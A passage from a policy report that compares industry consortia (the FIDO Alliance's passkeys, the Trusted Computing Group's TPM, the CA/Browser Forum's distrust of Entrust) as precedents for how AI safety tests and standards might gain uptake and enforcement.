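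AILuminate reaches the third level on the scale of uptake for the systems in its named results, because MLCommons ran the test with prompts the developers had not chosen. The test isn't fully independent, since employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia helped build it and sponsors could choose to have their systems included. The jailbreak test works at a technical level, but its results leave out the names, so nobody can use them to hold a company accountable.

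The virology test has come closer to affecting a decision. Anthropic published Claude Opus 4's result alongside those of the other biological tests it ran before applying stricter safeguards to the model. No single score decided this, and the Forum advises companies to combine several kinds of evidence. The test probably contributed to Anthropic's judgment, but Anthropic still released the model, with the extra safeguards in place.

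A large customer could give AILuminate more influence by refusing to buy any chatbot graded below Very Good. MLCommons already lets companies request tests of their systems, so a supplier could get a grade without waiting for the next public round. The customer would have to insist on a recent result for the exact product, including its filters, because Mistral's models moved by a whole grade when MLCommons tested them with moderation.

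## How did the FIDO Alliance turn a specification into everyday practice?

The FIDO Alliance, a consortium that writes specifications for logging in without a password, published the first of them in December 2014. This work led to passkeys, which replace passwords. Ordinary users saw little of it until 2022, when Apple and Google began building passkeys into devices people already owned. Companies adopted passkeys largely because their customers could log in faster and with fewer failures, which benefits a company even if no others adopt them. In May, the FIDO Alliance (2026) estimated that people were using 5 billion passkeys. Passwords are still the most common way to log in, and few services make their users give them up.

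### What is wrong with passwords

A password is a secret that a user shares with a website, so anyone who learns it can log in. In a phishing attack, a criminal builds a copy of a bank's website and waits for customers to type in their passwords. Because people reuse passwords, criminals also steal them from poorly protected sites and try them on better protected ones. A survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries for the FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* found that 17 percent knew that someone had broken into at least one of their accounts in the past year.

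Many services also ask for a one-time code, sent by text message or generated by an app. This stops a thief who has only the password, but a fake site can ask for the code too and pass it to the real site within seconds.

### One login, genuine and fraudulent

FIDO's method replaces the shared secret with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The user's device keeps the private key, which can sign a message. The website stores the public key, which can check a signature but not make one, so a thief who steals the website's database can't use it to log in. *Security Keys* (Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that Google developed for small USB devices with a button. Passkeys on a phone work similarly, with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN instead of the button.

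The device makes a new key pair for each site where the user registers, so two sites can't recognise the same customer by comparing public keys. *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (2026) explains that the user's fingerprint also never leaves the device.

Suppose a customer has registered a device with bank.com. An attacker runs a copy of the bank's website at bamk.com and opens the real login page whenever a victim arrives.

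| Step | Genuine login at bank.com | Fraudulent login at bamk.com |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Challenge | The bank sends a new random number | The attacker gets a new number from the bank and passes it on |
| 2. Address | The browser gives the device the number and the address bank.com | The browser gives the device the number and the address bamk.com |
| 3. Key | The device finds the key it made for bank.com | The device has no key for bamk.com and refuses |
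| 4. Signature | The customer presses the button, and the device signs the number and the address | The device signs nothing |
| 5. Check | The bank checks the signature with the public key and lets the customer in | The attacker has nothing to send to the bank |

The customer doesn't have to notice the misspelling, because the browser supplies the address. Even if the attacker persuaded the customer to register the device at bamk.com, the bank would reject the device's signature, because it would be made with a different key and for the wrong address. An old signature from a genuine login wouldn't work either, because the bank sends a different number each time.

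The method protects only the login, so malicious software on the customer's computer can still act while the customer is logged in. Lang and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might change the amount of a bank transfer before the customer presses the button, because the device has no trusted screen to display the amount.

### From six founders to passkeys

According to the FIDO Alliance's own history, the design grew out of discussions among makers of fingerprint sensors, device distributors and other experts. They decided that a fingerprint should unlock a key on the device, so that the fingerprint would never have to travel over the internet. Agnitio, Infineon, Lenovo, Nok Nok Labs, PayPal and Validity founded the Alliance in the summer of 2012 and announced it on 12 February 2013 in *Lenovo, Nok Nok Labs, PayPal, and Validity Lead an Open Industry Alliance*.

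None of the six made a major web browser, so they would have found it hard to change how people log in to websites. Google and Microsoft joined in 2013. By January 2015, the Alliance's president came from Microsoft and one of its vice presidents from Google (FIDO Alliance, 2015).

| Date | Output | Status | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Universal Authentication Framework (UAF) 1.0 | Approved specification | Login without a password, usually with a fingerprint on a phone |
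| December 2014 | Universal Second Factor (U2F) 1.0 | Approved specification | A physical key as a second step after the password |
| March 2019 | WebAuthn Level 1 | W3C standard | A common way for websites to request a signature through any browser |
| 2022 | Passkeys | Feature of phones and computers | Copies of a key on all of a person's devices |
| August 2025 | Credential Exchange Format 1.0 | Approved specification | A common format for moving passkeys between password managers |

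The Alliance took its work on browsers to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), where browser makers already agreed on common standards. The resulting standard, WebAuthn, covers communication between the website and the browser. A FIDO specification, the Client to Authenticator Protocol, covers communication between the browser and a separate device, such as a USB key. Together they are called FIDO2.

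The move to W3C also reduced the risk of patent disputes. Alliance members had promised not to enforce their patents against other members that implemented its final specifications, but W3C requires companies that work on a standard to license any patents essential to it to everyone for free. A small company could therefore add WebAuthn to its website without negotiating with Google or Microsoft.

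### What certification controls

Every FIDO Certified product must pass conformance and compatibility tests. A device or program that holds keys must also pass a security evaluation. The main levels of this evaluation differ in which attacks the product should withstand and who evaluates it.

| Level | Attacks the product should withstand | Who evaluates it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and other basic remote attacks | The Alliance, from the maker's answers to a questionnaire |
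| 2 | Malicious software that has taken over the operating system | An accredited laboratory |
| 3 | Physical attacks on the device's circuits | An accredited laboratory |
| 3+ | Physical attacks on the chip itself | An accredited laboratory |

Biometric Update describes a separate programme in which independent laboratories test how well fingerprint and face sensors recognise people and resist fakes.

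The Alliance also runs a metadata service that lists products that hold keys. For each model, the list gives its certification level and any reported problems, such as a security flaw or a withdrawn certificate. An employer can use the list to accept only models at Level 2 or above, because a security key can supply a signed attestation of its model when someone registers it. Lang and colleagues recommended that each batch of keys share one attestation certificate, so that a website can refuse a faulty batch without being able to identify individual owners.

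These checks matter more to employers than to consumers. Most consumer websites accept any device that follows the specification, certified or not, and the passkeys that phones copy between devices usually come without an attestation. The Alliance can withdraw its certification mark, but it can't keep a product from working. C2PA has more formal control through its trust list, yet FIDO's specifications have spread further, so certification is unlikely to be the main reason for their success.

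### What Google found with its own staff

Google gave security keys to more than 50,000 employees and compared them with the one-time codes they replaced. Lang and colleagues, who worked at Google, report these results:

- *Failures.* Three percent of logins with one-time codes failed in the period they studied, and none with security keys.
- *Time.* Employees logged in markedly faster with keys, partly because most had a tiny key that stayed in the computer.
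- *Support.* Codes led to more requests for help than keys in every period with data from July 2014 to November 2015. Google's support staff estimated that the switch saved thousands of hours a year.
- *Cost.* Each key cost about as much as the code-generating device it replaced, but Google spent more overall because employees got about two each.

This was not a randomised experiment, and Google was evaluating a technology it had helped design. The login times came from a two-day period, which could over-represent people who logged in often and had the most practice. But Google had good reason to measure its own support costs accurately, and failures fell to zero.

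The study could not measure how many phishing attacks the keys had prevented. Google later required all its employees to use keys, whereas before 2017 some had still relied on codes from an app (Krebs on Security, 2018). HotHardware's *Google Leverages Hardware Security Keys To Protect Employees From Phishing Scams* reported that no accounts had been compromised since the company introduced keys for all 85,000 workers. There was no comparison group, and Google has other defences. Still, phishers have good reason to target Google's staff, and the result is what one would expect from the keys' design.

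### Why adoption was slow and then sped up

Google benefited from security keys whether or not other companies used them. Most other companies first needed their customers to have a suitable device and browser, and customers had little reason to buy a key until many websites accepted one. Google could get around this because it made the Chrome browser, ran popular websites and could give keys to its own staff.

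Few others could do the same. Lang and colleagues could name only three large services that used the keys (Google, Dropbox and GitHub) and one major browser with built-in support. According to Shamas (2026), the Alliance's marketing chief, there were just over 100 certified products in 2016. A key could cost as little as $6, but its owner had to carry it and keep a spare in case they lost it.

WebAuthn solved part of the problem in 2019 by giving websites one interface that worked in every major browser. The phone makers then removed the need to buy anything. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) reports that Google announced passkey support for Android and Chrome in May 2022, and that Apple added passkeys to its phones, tablets and computers that September. Microsoft followed. These three Alliance members controlled most of the world's browsers and operating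 systems, so they could deliver passkeys to billions of people through ordinary software updates.

Apple and Google also made losing a device less of a problem. A private key on a USB stick stays there, so an owner who loses the stick has to register again. Apple and Google keep encrypted copies of passkeys in the cloud and put them on a new phone when the owner signs in. This is slightly less secure, because a thief who takes over the cloud account may get the passkeys too. But ordinary people would probably not have accepted a login method that locked them out whenever they broke a phone.

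Once most customers had a suitable device, a website could benefit from offering passkeys even if other websites did not. The FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025) collected figures from nine members that had offered passkeys for one to three years, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, PayPal and TikTok.

| Measure | Passkeys | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Successful logins | 93% | 63% |
| Average time to log in | 8.5 seconds | 31.2 seconds |

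These members also reported up to 81 percent fewer login-related help-desk incidents. In a separate case study, the FIDO Alliance reports that 18 percent of active users on the games platform Roblox had adopted passkeys and that their logins succeeded more often.

These are the Alliance's own figures, from companies that had already chosen passkeys. People who set up a passkey may also be better at logging in than those who don't, which would exaggerate the difference. Harris (2025), in *Passkeys Are Twice As Successful As Other Authentication Methods, Says FIDO*, described the success rate as more than double that of other methods, when it is about one and a half times as high. Even a much smaller improvement would be valuable to a shop, since a customer who can't log in may not buy anything.

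The US government also created demand. In January 2022, the White House budget office told federal agencies to require phishing-resistant login for staff and offer it to public users of their systems. It accepted both WebAuthn and the smart cards many agencies already used. The Department of Agriculture used FIDO for about 40,000 people, including seasonal workers who could not get a smart card. The order gave suppliers a large, reliable market, but it came only four months before Google's announcement, so it wasn't why companies had spent the previous decade on the technology. It probably helped passkeys spread more at work than in shopping apps.

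FIDO's history suggests that a specification spreads most easily when it benefits each adopter individually. A company that drops passkeys faces no fine, but more of its users' logins fail. Much AI safety work lacks this advantage. A developer that tests whether its model could help someone build biological weapons pays for the tests, while most of the benefit goes to the public. FIDO is therefore a better precedent for AI consortium outputs that save their users money, such as a service that removes duplicate reports of software flaws, than for limits on what a developer may release.

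### How much people use passkeys now

The number of passkeys in use makes passkey logins seem more common than they are, because one person can have dozens of passkeys and still type a password most of the time.

| Measure | Result | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers who had enabled a passkey on at least some accounts | 75% | April 2026 | FIDO Alliance survey |
| Consumers who said they used passkeys whenever possible or most of the time | 49% | April 2026 | FIDO Alliance survey |
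| Accounts with a passkey at nine member companies | 36% | October 2025 | FIDO Alliance |
| Logins with a passkey at those companies | 26% | October 2025 | FIDO Alliance |
| Dashlane users' logins with a passkey at Google | 28% | July 2025 to June 2026 | Dashlane |
| The same at PayPal, Amazon and eBay | 18%, 17% and 8% | July 2025 to June 2026 | Dashlane |

*Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the number of passkey logins nearly doubled in a year, so use is growing quickly from a fairly low level. The figures come from Dashlane, which sells a password manager, and are based on millions of logins. They are more reliable than a survey because they record what people did, though Dashlane's customers may not be typical. These customers probably care more about security than most people, but they also have software that makes passwords easier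 to use.

Passkey support also rises strongly with a website's popularity, according to Bhardwaj and Sastry, who built software to look for it on the 100,000 most popular sites. They also found that many sites offered passkeys only indirectly, for example through a "sign in with Google" button. SC Media's *Website shames companies for not offering passkeys* (2026) reported in June that one in four major apps and services still lacked passkeys, including Netflix and Spotify.

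The Alliance's survey of 1,400 decision-makers found that 68 percent of organisations had deployed passkeys or were deploying or testing them. But in 57 percent, employees still mainly logged in with a method that an attacker could phish. Even among security professionals, 87 percent of whom knew about passkeys, 43 percent still used passwords to log in to work, according to a survey by Yubico, which sells security keys, and the login company Okta (Pogorelec, 2026, *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*).

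Many companies have implemented FIDO's specifications, and laboratories test some of the products. Some employers, including US federal agencies, require phishing-resistant login. Most consumer services are not required to follow the specifications.

### Passwords, lost devices and lock-in

Most sites that offer passkeys keep the password as an alternative, which leaves a way around the protection. The attacker at bamk.com can show a message that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the password and a one-time code. If the real bank still accepts those, the attacker gets in. Adding passkeys makes logins faster right away, but a company gets the full security benefit only when it stops accepting passwords.

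Self-interest gives a company less reason to take that last step, because a customer who can't use the new method may leave. Muncaster reports that very few services force the change, although LY Corporation has set a deadline of spring 2027 for users of Yahoo Japan. Governments are being careful too. In September, the UK began offering passkeys as an alternative to passwords on GOV.UK One Login, which has more than 23 million users (Jadhav, 2026, *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*).

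Account recovery is a similar weakness. Someone who loses both a phone and access to the cloud account that holds its passkeys needs another way to sign in. Many sites send a link by email or a code by text message, so an attacker can target the email account or the phone number instead. In the Alliance's workforce survey, 89 percent of organisations were confident that they could restore an employee's access, though this is only their own estimate. An employer can also ask a manager to confirm who someone is, while a website with millions of customers has no equally easy check.

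Syncing also ties people to the company that stores their passkeys. Someone who moved from an iPhone to an Android phone often had to create a new passkey at every site, unless they had kept their passkeys in a separate password manager. The Credential Exchange Format should make switching easier as more password managers support it. This may worry employers, because an employee who can move a passkey can also copy the key to a work account onto a personal device. In the Alliance's survey, 39 percent of organisations with technical or security concerns about passkeys named this kind of export as a risk. Employers can require passkeys that never leave one device, but then they have to deal with every lost device themselves.

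## What did the Trusted Computing Group get into use, and what did it not?

The Trusted Computing Group, a consortium of chip, computer and software makers, got its security chip into almost every new PC. The chip, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), now commonly protects the keys to encrypted disks. Its most ambitious function, remote attestation, lets one computer prove to another which software it started with. Organisations use attestation on machines they own, but it is rarely used between strangers on the internet. In 2017 researchers found that certified TPMs had been generating weak keys for years.

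### How a TPM works

A TPM is a small processor with its own memory, usually soldered to a PC's main circuit board. Intel also offers a version in firmware, the built-in software that controls a computer's hardware, so a PC maker does not have to buy a separate chip. *TALUS* (2023), a technical report on processor security, calls the TPM the most widely deployed trusted computing technology on ordinary computers.

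The TPM's simplest job is to keep keys where other software can't copy them. The Linux developer Matthew Garrett (mjg59, 2013) explains in *A short introduction to TPMs* that the TPM creates a master key when the owner sets it up. The TPM encrypts other keys with this key, and the computer stores the encrypted copies on its disk. A thief who copies the disk can't use those keys, because no other TPM can decrypt them.

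A cleverer thief might replace the operating system with one that asks the TPM for a key and then leaks it. To prevent this, the TPM has registers that record what has run since the computer started. Software can't write a value of its own choice into these registers. It can only extend them with a new hash:

new value = hash(old value ‖ measurement)

The measurement is the hash of the next program to run, and ‖ means joining the two values end to end.

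Suppose a PC starts in two steps. The firmware loads a small program called a bootloader, which then loads the operating system. The table compares a normal start with one where an attacker has altered the bootloader. The hashes are invented and only four characters long.

| Step | Register after a normal start | Register with an altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Power on | 0000 | 0000 |
| 1. Firmware measures the bootloader | hash(0000 ‖ 7c1e) = 93b2 | hash(0000 ‖ e405) = 1fa8 |
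| 2. Bootloader measures the operating system | hash(93b2 ‖ 58d0) = c67f | hash(1fa8 ‖ 58d0) = 2b9e |

The final values differ even though the operating system is the same. The altered bootloader could report a false measurement in step 2, but its own hash is already in the register. To reach c67f, it would need a measurement that produces that value when joined to 1fa8 and hashed, and nobody can find one when the hash is full length. The record still depends on the first piece of code being genuine, because nothing runs before that code to measure it, as *simTPM* (2019) explains.

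Other programs can act on the TPM's record, although the TPM itself does not block any software. BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, can *seal* its key to certain register values, so that the TPM releases the key only when the registers match. If they don't, the PC asks for a recovery key. An owner who includes the firmware's measurement among those values may have to enter the recovery key after every firmware update. Leaving that measurement out would let an attacker get in by replacing the firmware.

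Remote attestation uses the same registers to convince another computer.

1. The other computer sends a new random number and a list of the registers it wants to see.
2. The TPM signs the number and the register values with an attestation key.
3. The other computer checks the signature and the number, and decides whether to accept the values.

A bank that expected the value c67f could reject the PC with the altered bootloader. As in a FIDO login, the random number makes old answers useless.

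### From the 1999 alliance to Windows 11

IBM was selling PCs with its own security chip before there was a shared design. Safford (2002), who worked at IBM but was giving a personal view, writes in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* that other companies were looking at similar products and needed a common standard. Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) in October 1999, and the Trusted Computing Group succeeded it in 2003.

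The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson gave a less flattering account of the alliance's origin. Anderson (2003) wrote in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* that Intel formed a consortium to "seek safety in numbers" because the public had reacted badly to Intel's plan to put a serial number in its Pentium III processor.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2002 | IBM starts selling ThinkPad laptops with an early TPM |
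| 2003 | The Group publishes version 1.2 |
| January 2007 | Microsoft releases BitLocker to consumers with Windows Vista |
| July 2007 | The US Defense Department tells its buyers to choose computers with version 1.2 or later where available |
| 2009 | Version 1.2 becomes an international standard, ISO/IEC 11889 |
| April 2014 | The Group announces version 2.0, which ISO adopts in 2015 |
| July 2016 | Microsoft requires most new models of Windows 10 PC to have version 2.0 switched on |
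| October 2021 | Microsoft releases Windows 11, which requires version 2.0 |

*Benchmarking the True Random Number Generator of TPM Chips* (2010) reports that version 1.1 of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) had very little success on the market. Version 1.2 did better, but it depended on SHA-1, a hash function that cryptographers were already abandoning. Version 2.0 lets manufacturers use newer algorithms.

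The Group wrote the TPM specification, but customers and one of its members, Microsoft, made the chip compulsory. The Defense Department's rule gave suppliers a reason to include a TPM. Microsoft's rules extended the requirement to nearly the whole PC market, because a manufacturer normally can't sell a machine with Windows 11 unless it has one. The ISO standard didn't require anyone to build a TPM.

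Microsoft's decision also left many people with older PCs unable to officially upgrade to Windows 11, and ordinary support for Windows 10 ended in October 2025.

### A chip in the box is not a chip in use

Many TPMs went unused for years. The Group wanted owners to opt in, and many early PCs came with the chip switched off. Little software used it anyway. In 2013 mjg59 thought the chip's random number generator was probably its most useful part for most people. The chips were also slow. The one in mjg59's laptop took 1.5 seconds to load a key and decrypt five bytes.

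The 2019 paper *simTPM* lists several real uses of the TPM, including disk encryption on Windows and Linux, private network connections and the Chrome browser. Windows can also keep the private keys for FIDO logins in the TPM. Microsoft now turns on disk encryption by default on many new PCs, so people can benefit from the chip without knowing about it.

There seems to be no public count of how many TPMs protect a key that someone relies on. *TPM-FAIL* (2019), a study of attacks on the chips, says that almost all modern computers have version 2.0, but that doesn't show how many owners use it.

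Disk encryption had an advantage over attestation because it protects a laptop's owner regardless of what anyone else does, whereas attestation is useful only if another computer requests it and can evaluate the response.

### Why attestation stayed mostly within organisations

Attestation works best when one organisation owns both the computer being checked and the computer checking it. mjg59 describes cloud projects that check a server's state before giving it work. The cloud operator knows what software to expect, and identifying one of its own servers raises no privacy problem.

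The Trusted Computing Group has since applied related ideas to AI. In March 2025 it published a white paper on confidential computing, which protects data from other software, and often from the machine's operator, while a processor is working on it. The paper uses AI inference (running a trained model) as its example and covers requirements about where data may be kept.

Privacy was the first obstacle to attestation between strangers. Each TPM has a unique endorsement key that can be used to show that the TPM is genuine. If websites could see this key, they could recognise the same PC across different sites. The Group's first solution was to let the TPM make a different attestation key for each site, with a trusted authority confirming that each key came from a genuine TPM.

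However, that authority could link all of a customer's keys, and anyone who broke into it could fake attestations. In 2013 mjg59 knew of no public authority that people trusted, and most TPMs lacked the certificate needed to use one. Safford had reported in 2002 that IBM had never recorded its chips' endorsement keys, because no customer had asked it to.

Version 1.2 also let owners delete the endorsement key. But FIDIS, a European research project on digital identity, pointed out that this would invalidate every certificate linked to the key.

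Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published a better answer in 2004, called direct anonymous attestation. A TPM first proves to an issuer that it is genuine and receives a certificate for a secret that the issuer never sees. It can then prove to any website that it has a valid certificate without revealing which one. Even if the issuer and the website work together, they can't identify the TPM. If someone extracts a TPM's secret and publishes it, websites can recognise and reject proofs made with it.

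The Group included this method in version 1.2 to address privacy concerns, and later made it optional for PCs. Attestation between strangers did not become common even after the specification included a solution, so privacy can't have been the only obstacle.

Keeping lists of acceptable measurements was probably a bigger problem. A register value can show exactly which software started, but not whether that software is safe. Suppose one model of PC has five firmware versions, four bootloaders and ten operating system versions in use. They can produce 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 legitimate final values.

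The PC can make this easier by sending a log of the separate measurements. The website recomputes the register from the log, and then needs only 5 + 4 + 10 = 19 known hashes. But someone has to collect those hashes for every model, add new ones after each update, and decide which versions are safe.

Schoen (2004), of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), warned in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95* that it might cost millions of dollars to show that a new platform was as secure as an old one. Companies would have good reason to check only the most popular systems, which would make the rest even less popular. The Group now has a format for signed lists of expected measurements. These lists save work for common products, but they don't help someone who builds their own version of Linux.

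Attestation between strangers has become common on phones. Apple and Google offer services that help a bank's app check whether it is running on a genuine, unmodified device. Each company controls the operating system or approves the devices that run it, so it can maintain the list that nobody maintained for PCs. Neither service depends on the Group's chip.

Google's engineers proposed something similar for web browsers in 2023 but dropped it within months after strong objections. Adoption may be growing in PC games. *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, released in November 2025, requires TPM 2.0 as part of its defences against cheating.

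### Who controls the computer?

Public distrust was another obstacle, and it began before most people owned a TPM. Anderson argued that trusted computing would transfer control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. A film company could send its films only to players that charged for every viewing, and a government could force every computer with a copy of a document to delete it.

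Anderson's main economic worry was lock-in. In 2003 a law firm could switch from Microsoft Office to a rival by retraining its staff and converting its files. If a thousand clients had sent it protected documents, it might need permission from each of them to switch. A computer's owner could still turn the chip off, but would lose access to protected files and services. Anderson thought that loss might be intolerable by 2008.

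EFF had a narrower objection. Schoen (2003) accepted in *Trusted Computing* that protected keys and sealing could make PCs safer, but thought attestation treated the owner as an enemy. At the time, if a bank's website required Internet Explorer, a customer could use another browser and set it to identify itself as Internet Explorer. Reliable attestation would prevent this.

Schoen proposed Owner Override, which would let an owner sitting at the PC, but not a virus, make the TPM report a false state. Other computers could still detect changes made without the owner's knowledge, but the owner could keep their own changes secret. The disadvantage was that attestation could not stop the owner from cheating in an online game. Schoen reported in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the Group's member companies had resisted the idea.

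In reply to an earlier version of Anderson's paper, Safford had written that critics were confusing the TPM chip with copy protection and with Palladium, a separate Microsoft project. The chip could not stop a program from running and held no list of banned software. It was also poorly suited to copy protection, because its designers had not tried to make it resist physical attacks by its owner. By August 2003 Anderson was describing the chip as a passive monitor, which was closer to Safford's account.

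This reply corrected mistakes but did not deal with EFF's main concern, which was what other companies might demand once attestation existed. The Group tried to address that concern with principles: owners should choose whether to use the technology, and companies should not coerce them.

Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2005) praised the Group's principles for admitting difficult conflicts, but found no way to enforce them. The Group described them as guidance and conceded that there was "little the TCG organization can do" about a manufacturer determined to ignore them. Anderson had suggested that the Group could use patent licensing to control how companies used the technology, but the Center doubted that members would agree to pool their patents.

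The draft principles also had a large loophole. Schoen noted that they allowed coercion where it was "completely appropriate", which could depend on whether an industry thought coercion necessary to stay in business. The Trusted Computing Group's *Condemning and Defeating Surveillance Through Open Security Standards* (2015) still said that the principles guided all the group's work. The principles were published but had no mechanism to take them further on the scale of uptake.

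Critics' worst predictions have not come true on PCs. Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner who calls the technology "treacherous computing", judged in 2015 that the TPM had failed as a tool for copy protection. He later warned that TPM 2.0 had revived the threat. The critics may have helped to prevent what they predicted, but the missing certificates and lists would have made it hard to bring about anyway. Film companies got much of the control they wanted through other hardware.

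### What certification missed

Infineon, a German company that makes many TPMs, wrote in *Technology, Implementation and Application of the Trusted Computing Group Standard (TCG)* (2004) that data protected by a TPM was "virtually impervious to attack". It added that the technology could not provide complete security. In October 2017, researchers announced that Infineon's chips had been making weak keys since 2012 at the latest, a flaw that became known as ROCA.

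It affected RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signing. An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers. Anyone can see their product, so the key is safe only if nobody can work out the primes from it. According to Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, Infineon's software produced every prime *p* with this formula:

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

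*M* is a known number, so only *k* and *a* are secret. In the smallest keys the researchers studied, *k* has 37 bits and *a* has 62. Each 256-bit prime therefore has only 99 bits of randomness. The researchers used this pattern to recover the primes from the public key alone.

TPMs that follow version 1.2 use 2,048-bit RSA keys. *Public disclosure*, from CRoCS, the Masaryk University research centre that helped find the flaw, puts the cost of breaking a vulnerable key at $20,000 to $40,000. That would deter an ordinary laptop thief, but not a spy who wanted a particular company's secrets. About 24 percent of the 41 laptop models the researchers sampled produced vulnerable keys. They argued that an attacker could decrypt a stolen laptop that used BitLocker with a TPM and PIN, but did not test this.

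The affected products had passed evaluations under two respected schemes, the US government's FIPS 140-2 and the international Common Criteria. Infineon submitted the relevant software for certification without its source code, only in compiled form. FIPS 140-2 may have encouraged this kind of design, because it requires primes with certain mathematical properties, which is one reason to construct them instead of picking them at random. The researchers thought it more likely that Infineon wanted to generate keys faster.

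Evaluators might have caught the problem without seeing the code by running statistical tests on a large sample of keys, though they would first have had to think of doing so. The researchers became suspicious after studying many keys and finding patterns that random primes should not have. Once they understood the formula, their software could recognise a weak key in microseconds.

In 2019 *TPM-FAIL* showed that attackers could recover keys from some TPMs by measuring how long the devices took to sign data. This failure is harder to excuse than the previous one because the Group's own certification profile requires protection against timing attacks, and one of the vulnerable chips had a Common Criteria certificate. Certification is therefore useful evidence that a laboratory examined a product, but it doesn't guarantee that the product resists even the attacks the laboratory was supposed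 to check for.

Private disclosure did more than certification to limit the damage from ROCA. The researchers told Infineon in February 2017 and waited eight months before telling the public. By then Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had released updates or instructions. Owners still had to install the updates and replace their weak keys, including keys for a chip many had never knowingly used.

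## What made the rules of other industry bodies enforceable?

Industry rules have been enforceable when someone else controlled something a company needed and was willing to take it away if the company broke the rules. Browser makers can stop trusting a company's website certificates, card networks can fine a shop's bank, and a regulator can shut a nuclear plant. The chemical industry wrote more than 100 detailed practices, but for over a decade no company was expelled for ignoring them, and members cut their pollution no faster than other firms.

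FIDO's logins spread largely because they saved each company money. Most of the rules below cost money to follow, so they are a better test of enforcement.

| Body | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What a company can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA/Browser Forum | Certificate issuers and browser makers | Auditors, browser makers and anyone who reads the public logs | Browsers' trust in its certificates |
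| PCI Security Standards Council | Card networks | Outside assessors, though small shops check themselves | Money, or the right to handle card payments |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Nuclear operators | Inspectors, many of them from other plants | Its reputation among its peers, cheaper insurance and, through the regulator, permission to run |
| Responsible Care | Chemical manufacturers | The companies themselves, then outside auditors from 2005 | Membership of the trade association |

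### A missing link that ended a business

When a browser connects to bank.com, the site presents a certificate, a signed file in which an issuer vouches that the site controls that address. The browser accepts the certificate only if the issuer is on a list of trusted issuers. The CA/Browser Forum writes the rules that issuers must follow, but it can't remove an issuer from a list. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep a list and decide separately which issuers stay on it.

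In March 2024 a Google employee noticed that certificates from Entrust, an issuer for more than two decades, lacked a required link to the company's written policies. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) puts the number of faulty certificates at about 26,668.

The missing link put no user in obvious danger, but the Forum's rules gave Entrust five days to revoke the certificates. Entrust at first refused and kept issuing certificates with the same fault. It argued publicly that revoking them would hurt its customers and the wider system, and it proposed changing the rule. After heavy criticism it agreed to revoke the certificates, but by 1 May it had revoked only 55 percent of them.

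| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | A Google employee reports the error |
| 1 May 2024 | Entrust has revoked 14,736 of the 26,668 certificates |
| 7 June 2024 | Mozilla's deadline for a plan to restore trust |
| Late June 2024 | Google says Chrome will stop trusting new Entrust certificates |
| 31 July 2024 | Mozilla announces the same for Firefox |
| November 2024 | The cut-offs take effect, first in Chrome, then at Apple and Mozilla |
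| January 2025 | Entrust announces the sale of its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo |
| September 2025 | Entrust completes the handover |

The browser makers punished Entrust for a pattern of conduct more than for the missing link. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Entrust had made similar mistakes in 2020, and Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, found its new commitments "not meaningfully different" from those it made then. Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), largely accepts the charge in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* and admits that the company gave customers extra time that the rules did not allow.

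This punishment was practical for two reasons. Issuers record their certificates in public logs, so outsiders could count the faulty ones without Entrust's help. And the browsers rejected only new certificates, so customers could keep their existing ones until they expired and then buy from someone else. Google had used a similar staged approach in 2017 and 2018 against Symantec, then one of the world's largest issuers, which sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

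The punishment did not work as intended outside browsers. Many other programs also use Mozilla's list, and SSLMate's *Entrust Distrust More Disruptive Than Intended* found that most of them would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, while a few would wrongly reject old ones.

It also gives a handful of browser makers great power over a whole industry. Google runs its own certificate issuer, so it was removing a competitor. Mozilla does not, and it reached the same decision a month later, which makes a commercial motive less likely. But an issuer that a browser maker treated unfairly would have no obvious place to appeal.

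### Two votes on the same question

Browser makers have long wanted shorter certificate lifetimes. A certificate is accurate when it is issued, but the address may later get a new owner or someone may steal the site's key. Browsers often fail to detect that an issuer has revoked a certificate, but they reliably detect that one has expired.

A Forum rule needs the support of two-thirds of the issuers that vote for or against it and more than half of the browser side. In September 2019, Google proposed cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 825 days to 398, and the issuers blocked it. In April 2025, Apple proposed cutting it to 47 days, and no issuer objected.

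| | Issuers for | Issuers against | Issuers abstaining | Browser side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: 398 days | 11 | 20 | 2 | 7 for, 0 against |
| 2025: 47 days | 25 | 0 | 5 | 4 for, 0 against |

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) and *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) list every vote by name. At least six issuers that voted against the milder 2019 proposal, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, voted for the stricter 2025 one. Another three, including Entrust, moved from opposing to abstaining.

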